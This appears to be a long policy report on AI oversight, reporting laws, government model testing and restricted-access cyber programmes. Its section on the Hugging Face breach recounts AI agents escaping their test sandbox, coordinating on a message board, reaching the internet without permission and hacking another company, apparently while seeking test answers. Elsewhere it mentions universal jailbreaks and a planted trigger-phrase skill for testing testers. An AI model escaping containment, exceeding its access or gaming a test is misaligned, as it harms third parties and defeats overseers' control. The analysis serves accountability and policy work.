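Tiers work only if the people in the confidential tier can act on what they read. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report sitting in a state agency with limited authority has most of the drawbacks of disclosure and few of the benefits. Some state laws make this worse by restricting what officials may do with reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena want states to share such reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government. They add that the AI Act lets European officials share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the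 US government might learn about an American model from the EU.

A scheme of public summaries and confidential filings serves two other groups badly. Companies whose systems a model can attack need more than a summary, but they are not regulators and would not see the filings, so somebody must be responsible for warning them. Independent experts also depend on what is made public. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers outside the government and OpenAI quickly asked many of the best questions about it, using only the public facts. If companies had disclosed less publicly, far fewer people would have asked those questions. A sensible default would be to publish anything that does not identify a target, a technique or a gap in a safeguard, and to make the company justify withholding the rest.

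### When reports are due

Most developers now report when they release a model. This is convenient because the test results go into a system card the company was already writing, but it misses internal use that does not lead to a product. It also gives companies a reason to rush assessments before a launch. According to Arnold and Llerena, this is partly why METR has argued for regular reports.

A fixed reporting schedule is easy to enforce but can leave officials with information that is months out of date. Requiring a report after each significant change informs them sooner but relies on the developer to notice the change and admit that it is significant. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

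They also discuss a way to define "significant". A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that its use of a model is safe, and would have to report again whenever something invalidated that argument. A large jump in ability would require a full new report, while a quarter with little change would need only a short confirmation. They would still require a report on any new privileged use, even if the company thought its old safety case covered it. This approach would save a lot of paperwork, but the company would still decide whether its own argument had failed.

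Incidents need a different schedule, because the staff who can explain what happened are usually busy trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice first and give the details once it has dealt with the problem.

### How to check the reports

An outsider who cannot see a company's internal models will struggle to tell whether a report about them is accurate. Charnock and colleagues accept this but think developers have little reason to lie, since their published frameworks leave a written record that regulators could later hold against them. That seems right about outright lies, but the record is a weaker protection against vague or selective reports, which are harder to prove false.

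Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check what AI companies are doing, and several could support a disclosure law:

- Inspectors could work full time inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Five or more employees from different divisions could sign each report, so that a false one would need several people to go along with it.
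- The company could keep records of its experiments and hand them over on request.
- An AI system could review the company's code and tell inspectors only about breaches, which would protect trade secrets.
- The government could pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher wrote the list for an international ban on some AI research, among countries that would not trust one another, and much of it is therefore more intrusive than a reporting law needs. Signatures and record-keeping are a small enough burden to include in any law. Automated code review is the least ready, because inspectors would have to trust that the reviewing system was competent and that nobody had tampered with it.

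In the final phase of the plan proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had turned off some of their safeguards to get an accurate result. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a more capable research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and did not intend to release.

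The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported from METR's analysis that about 1,200 agents found a message board that earlier agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could go on. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders shut the service down, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and resumed hacking tests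 on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. It did not publish the earlier warning signs in full until 26 August, three months after its staff saw the first of them.

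OpenAI was slow to understand the breach but disclosed it quickly once it did. The company said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July what the message board meant, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What the rules required

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had been hurt, so only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could have applied. That category excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when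 it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

On the deception category, Arnold and Llerena note that public reports at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Even if they had, the incident would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to argue for a break-in that injured nobody and cost relatively little. The lawyers mainly object that a company must settle all these questions before it reports, when the point of a report is to help officials settle them.

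The table compares SB 53 with other rules, including some not yet in force. The reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI could have dated its discovery to 5 July, when it found the compromised service, or to 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, so the table gives two deadlines for each rule.

| Rule | Would it have covered the incident? | Deadline from 5 July | Deadline from 20 July |
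|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No; it has no incident reporting | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Probably not; same definition as California's | 8 July | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably, as a loss of control | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | Perhaps, but only through GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 to 20 July, depending on severity | 22 July to 4 August |

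The July FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, so a company would have to report one even if nobody had been hurt. A report on 8 July would have reached officials three days before the break-in began. They might still not have prevented it, since they would have had to see the significance of something that OpenAI's own staff had missed. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, evidently thought the bill needed more. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he asked in August for new language on containing models.

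Europe's rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the research model that led the attack.

Even a mandatory report might have contained very little. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They list questions they would want answered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen anything similar before. To answer the last question, the company would have had to disclose the events of May and June.

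OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, and they published 91 pages. But the company set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the researchers could look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gave the period as 26 June to 13 July; both periods leave out May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

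State attorneys general then used their general powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama sent a subpoena. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but might not cover signs like those in May, when the agents had got onto the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

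### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on day 0. Its staff start using it on day 10, partner companies get it on day 60 to secure their own software, and the public gets it on day 100. The table shows who would learn what under the executive order, SB 53 and the SAFE AI Act, the bill that would put government evaluators inside companies. It assumes that the order covers the model and that SAFE's main provisions have taken effect.

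| Day | Executive Order 14409 | SB 53 | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: training ends | The developer may ask officials whether the model is covered | Nobody outside learns anything new | Government evaluators can start testing |
| 10: internal use begins | No report is due | The state gets a summary of any internal risk assessment in the next quarterly filing, possibly as late as day 100 | Evaluators have already tested the model |
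| 30 | Officials may receive the model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No report is due | Officials can still block the model |
| 60: partners get the model | Partners, whom the developer may choose with officials, can use it; no results are published | The public gets a report that includes a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | SB 53's public report is still due |
| 100: public release | No report is due | A new report is due only if the developer has substantially changed the model | Evaluators have tested the model before release |

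Under the order, if the developer offered only the 30 days provided for in the Federal Register text, officials would get the model no earlier than day 30. By then the company's staff would have been using it for 20 days. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) suggested that the unpublished framework may limit a developer's own use of a model while the government evaluates it. If so, the developer would have to restrict a tool its researchers already relied on, which would give it a reason to offer officials a shorter test or none.

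SB 53 gives the public more information than the order does, and it does so 40 days before anyone can buy the model. In the worst case, however, its confidential reports arrive later than its public ones. If the developer sent a quarterly summary on day 9, the next would be due around day 100. State officials could therefore read about the model's risks in the public report on day 60, well before they received the confidential summary of its internal use.

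SAFE is the only one of the three that would give an outsider access to the model before the company's staff began using it.

Suppose the model breaks out of a test on day 25 and enters another company's network without hurting anyone. The executive order would not require a report, and SB 53 probably would not either. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer would have until day 28 to report it if it recognised the breakout as a loss of control on the day it happened.

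California could fairly easily shorten the reporting delay under SB 53 without putting evaluators inside companies. Under the timing that Charnock and colleagues propose, a developer would have to report a significant change in internal use when it happened, so the state would learn about the model soon after day 10 instead of around day 100.

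## Whether the government can test models and judge what it is told

A developer that reports a model's hacking scores may have run weak tests or left out the worst results. Officials can catch this only if they test the model themselves or have somebody they trust do it. Two federal bodies test frontier models. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has worked with developers longer. The NSA is far larger and, since June 2026, has made the final decision on which models count as covered.

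### CAISI's record

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That document also announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave CAISI access to models from five leading American developers.

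Companies have a reason to want this testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that technology companies could not carry out "evaluations tied to national security and public safety" on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company can hire chemists, but it can't easily find out which steps in making a weapon cause real weapons programmes to fail, because governments keep that secret. CAISI gets this expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists who take part in evaluations and give feedback. According to NIST, its members come from agencies including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and by May it included more than ten agencies.

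The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their quality. The best public evidence of CAISI's skill is the universal jailbreaks that government testers found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The company can easily verify a jailbreak by trying the prompt. A finding that a model is safe is much harder to verify, because a careless tester would reach the same conclusion as a careful one who found nothing.

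CAISI also depends on what developers choose to give it. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. CAISI has no power to require developers to provide these models.

### The halt to public reports

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while they carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. The Wall Street Journal revealed the instruction on 9 June and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

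Officials disagreed about the change, and some thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing". Her statement addresses the complaint about duplicated work better than the complaint about secrecy.

The security concern is partly valid, because a report explaining how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers. But it is a weaker reason to withhold overall results, and weaker still to withhold reports on Chinese models, which CAISI had also been publishing. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made this point to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with finding serious security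 vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

In the dispute over Fable 5, which Anthropic released on the day the Journal's report appeared, the only public account of CAISI's conclusions about the model comes from Anthropic, possibly because of the halt. Officials had good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret in June. But once Anthropic had blocked the technique and the export controls had ended, CAISI could have published a short finding on the main point in dispute, how much danger the technique had added.

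### Money, leadership and the White House

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News on 8 November. Divided among the five developers with agreements, that would be $2 million each, and CAISI must also fund its work on standards and Chinese models. The AP described the center as tiny and reported that staff had left. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests companies find it useful, though not necessarily that it is tough on them.

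The center has also lacked stable leadership. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, who spoke for CAISI when it announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to supervise difficult tests, and probably less standing to resist pressure over their results.

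Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier account from inside the administration supports theirs. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a 12 October report by The Information, cites a White House official who said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. If Cairncross accepted then, he was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

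The White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. Others told the AP that the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI and instead issued a statement citing the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

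There is a real case for the move, because a test result that arrives a week late is of little use to the people deciding about a release. But the same White House officials negotiate with the companies and want them to stay ahead of China, so they have reasons to play down an awkward finding. Critics quoted by the AP worry that officials could alter or mute results to suit the industry. Officials could also exaggerate findings against a company that had quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic has. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding in either direction, but such evidence would be hard to find while the center publishes nothing.

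### How CAISI and the NSA divide the work

Before June, CAISI led the government's testing of commercial models, and the NSA contributed through the TRAINS Taskforce. Trump's order put the NSA in the stronger position. The Federal Register text does not mention CAISI. Officials building the classified test must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult Commerce when setting the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlighted the choice of an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body like NIST, to make this decision.

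Reuters reports that CAISI still has a role in the testing framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI is probably still the main federal body testing whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons. The unpublished framework may set out the exact division of responsibilities.

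The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. It quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, who wrote that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all".

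This is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test and label without anyone's consent by buying access like any other customer. It is less convincing for an unreleased model that exists only on its developer's servers, because the NSA would need the company's help to run it and the order gives the agency no power to require that help.

### What classified testing gains and costs

Classified testing lets officials use material they could not show the public or most company staff. To test whether a model could break into the controllers at a particular type of power station, for example, the NSA could build a copy of the system, defend it as a real operator would, and include flaws that only intelligence agencies know about. This would be a much more realistic test than an undefended simulated network. Secrecy also prevents developers and attackers from seeing the test questions.

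The drawback is that fewer people can find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Errors are likely in work this new. For example, a faulty marking script could record successful attacks as failures and make a dangerous model look weak. When researchers publish a benchmark, users often notice such faults within weeks.

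Classification can also keep results from people who need them. Officials decide when to share assessments with developers, so a company might learn that its model was covered but not which skill caused concern, and would then struggle to design a safeguard. The NSA may also prefer not to disclose a flaw it could use for spying.

Officials can keep test questions secret without classifying the results. NIST does something like this in its AI Technology Evaluation, a separate voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it will reveal little about hacking or weapons at first. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark, which keeps its questions private but publishes scores, is closer to those subjects. The NSA could likewise keep its tasks classified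 but publish how it checked its own scoring.

### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force and coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he has experience making companies disclose information they would rather withhold. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

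The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that should end around 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The biosecurity and dual-use area goes beyond the June order.

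Four days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the task force was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. That approach needs good testers even more than a licensing system would. To show that a company misdescribed its safeguards, an FTC lawyer has to prove what the safeguards did, and a judge will expect evidence that the company can challenge.

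Clayton's appointment has not made it clear who is responsible for testing. As director of national intelligence, he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, but some of its leaders were due to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Treasury helped write the framework. A developer that thought a test result was wrong could reasonably complain to any of five offices, and no public document specifies which of them could correct the result.

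### Assessors outside the government

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes bringing in assessors from outside the agencies. They would come from federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for but universities or nonprofit companies run. The federation suggests MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

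Under the proposal, the Pentagon would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors working between the developers and the agencies. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government authorises cloud services for its own use. It accepts that another layer would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

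The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. They do rely on Pentagon funding, however, and a developer fighting the Pentagon in court, as Anthropic is, might doubt that they would treat it fairly. The plan would also do little for the public if the assessors' reports stayed classified. It would still be a worthwhile improvement, mainly because it would provide a second group of experts who could tell the NSA that its test was faulty.

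Google has proposed a supervised independent body instead. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, already writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers in this way. A similar body for AI could charge developers fees and offer salaries closer to the industry's, which CAISI would struggle to do on $10 million a year. If every developer had to use the same body, none could choose a more lenient assessor. But a handful of companies would provide most of its income and much of its expertise, so the supervisor would have to be strong enough to overrule it. CAISI, which has no permanent director, does not look ready to do that.

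The administration's own scheme asks less, since under the Joint Commitment each company hires its own auditor.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside assessor can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but the public may see little of it. Anthropic recently gave METR, which also studied the Hugging Face breach, access to internal data to examine how fast the company's AI development was speeding up. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

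METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and are easier to measure than open-ended work such as choosing what to research, so the speed-up in Anthropic's work as a whole could be different.

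Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But because the company under assessment decided what outsiders could read, they now have to take METR's main conclusion largely on trust. A government tester could have received the full version in confidence and checked whether the redacted evidence supported that conclusion.

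METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said that it understated the acceleration. Anthropic's internal data pointed to faster progress than the report suggested. An honest company can make this mistake, because its staff have to choose among several measures of progress, and a report can be out of date within weeks when progress is this fast. METR's review is still the clearest public case of an outside assessor correcting a frontier developer's account of itself.

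On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. This still differs from METR's account, which credited AI with most of a speed-up that had already happened. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced Anthropic, but the company could have been preparing the change anyway.

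Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could refuse next time. An assessor that needs a company's permission has a reason to accept limits like those OpenAI set on METR's study of the Hugging Face breach, because the alternative is no access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also rely on employees who will talk to them frankly. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

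OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

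Both sides could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators see confidential research needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and researchers can break those rules while trying to do useful work. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI enforced its policy fairly without seeing the rules, the messages and the findings of the investigation. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. Someone who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will probably check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's awkward question, or will not answer it.

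The law gives little protection to employees who disclose information to an outside evaluator such as METR. California protects staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, but METR is neither. Congress or a state could extend that protection to disclosures to an approved evaluator. Companies could also solve much of the problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, which staff may speak to the evaluator and about what.

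### Signs of a competent and independent tester

A tester's competence is easiest to judge when somebody else knows the right answer. A developer could make ten copies of a model and toss a coin for each to decide whether to train in a hidden dangerous skill, such as an ability to write exploits that appears only after a certain phrase. The tester would try to identify the copies with the skill. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. CAISI, the NSA and private evaluators could all take this test without publishing anything about a real model's weaknesses.

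Two testers could also examine the same model separately and then compare results. If CAISI found a serious jailbreak that the NSA missed, the NSA would know that its method had a gap. A slower check is to use later events. When a released model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the government could publish whether its testers had found it beforehand, as accident investigators do with safety inspections.

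An evaluator's independence depends on who funds it, who appoints its leaders and who controls what it publishes. A company-funded auditor would be more credible if somebody else selected it and the company could not end the contract over a bad result. Congress could make CAISI more independent by giving its director a fixed term, funding the center through its own budget line, and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation within a set time. Officials could still remove dangerous details, but they would have to say so and explain why, which is roughly what California asks of developers.

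The most persuasive evidence would be a record of findings that displeased whoever had power over the tester. For CAISI, this would mean publishing a serious fault in a model from a company the White House favours, or clearing a model from one it is fighting. METR has provided similar evidence by criticising Anthropic's risk report while relying on Anthropic for access. CAISI may have made such findings in private, but it can't show them to anyone outside the government until it is allowed to publish again.

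## How restricted-access programmes have worked with federal agencies

Besides testing frontier models, some agencies want to use them to find flaws in their own software before attackers do so with models of similar strength. They could seek access to Anthropic's best hacking models through Project Glasswing. When it opened in April 2026, this meant seeking help from a company that the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk a few weeks earlier.

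### Admission and security terms

Anthropic picked the first partners itself. It named 11 at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, partly to bring in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

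Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic did not list these requirements in June, but it published detailed terms on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. That programme had given security professionals access to weaker Claude models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

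| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | Teams that attack critical systems, such as power grids, with permission |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security terms | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks and limits on outbound network traffic | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
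| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the top tier. New applicants for it must show what they cannot do in the tier below. In the spring, Anthropic instead looked at how many people depended on an organisation's software. Running a power company no longer qualifies an applicant for Specialized Access, because Anthropic thinks most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access.

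Most of the security terms protect logins. Partners use Mythos over the internet and never hold its weights, so an intruder could get access by stealing a partner's credentials instead of breaking into Anthropic. Replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen key works.

### From finding to patch

Partners mostly scan their own code. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and Anthropic described the steps in an update on 22 May:

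1. The model scans a project and estimates the severity of each flaw.
2. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw and judges its severity again.
3. The reviewers check whether a fix already exists, then send the maintainer a detailed report.
4. The maintainer writes a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw.
5. Anthropic publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainer finishes one sooner.

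One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them when it published the hash.

By the May update, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 400 of them. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but it published a fuller account of its open-source work.

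| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. Reviewers agreed with its high or critical rating in only 62% of cases. Anthropic used that rate to estimate that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would prove serious. The estimate assumes that the reviewed flaws were typical, but reviewers may have started with the most promising ones. The 530 reports include 175 that no person had checked, which Anthropic sent because maintainers had asked for findings directly.

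### How many flaws maintainers have fixed since

Patching has fallen further behind. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings of all severities on Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

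*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the 217 as the result of Project Glasswing. That is too harsh, because the ledger covers Anthropic's open-source scanning and leaves out what partners fix in their own code. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The ledger probably misses some open-source fixes too. VulnCheck found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, although a CVE entry does not prove a patch exists.

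Even so, finding flaws has outpaced fixing them. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Companies that own their code patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, and the tool ran on a publicly available model weaker than Mythos. A model that is better at finding flaws does not solve the shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code.

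VulnCheck also counted the findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in those eight weeks. Some of the jump may be late record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But if other people are now finding the same flaws independently, attackers can find them too, and the head start that Glasswing was meant to give defenders is running out.

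According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic began sending unreviewed bug reports in October to open-source projects that opt in, through a service called OSS Scanner. The reports arrive sooner, but maintainers have to check them. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. This is a small sample from one heavily examined project, but the result is far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic's ledger gives for its findings.

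VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the number would also be low if maintainers had patched the flaws in time, which is the programme's purpose.

### What Anthropic learns and controls

A developer learns a great deal from running a restricted-access programme. Anthropic can see how skilled defenders use its model and where its safeguards hinder them. It normally requires members of the verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It also knows about tens of thousands of possible flaws that it has not made public.

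Anthropic decides how much to share about Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it. The 90-day disclosure convention is a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, but not to leave out a count of how many flaws Anthropic's partners had fixed, which would not help attackers.

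Partners' freedom to share findings was also in dispute at first. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Dario Amodei in May that no contract should stop anyone from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Such limits posed the greatest risk to smaller organisations outside the programme, because they run much of the same software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy amid this pressure. Anthropic was not required to make the change, and a company that received less attention from Congress might have kept its terms.

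Since August, Anthropic has also offered the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that security firms are building Mythos 5 into their products, so a hospital might receive a suggested patch but be unable to request an exploit. This could help far more defenders than direct access, with less risk. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects fix flaws and automate the work.

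### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April the company restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had recently criticised Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline that the site quotes.

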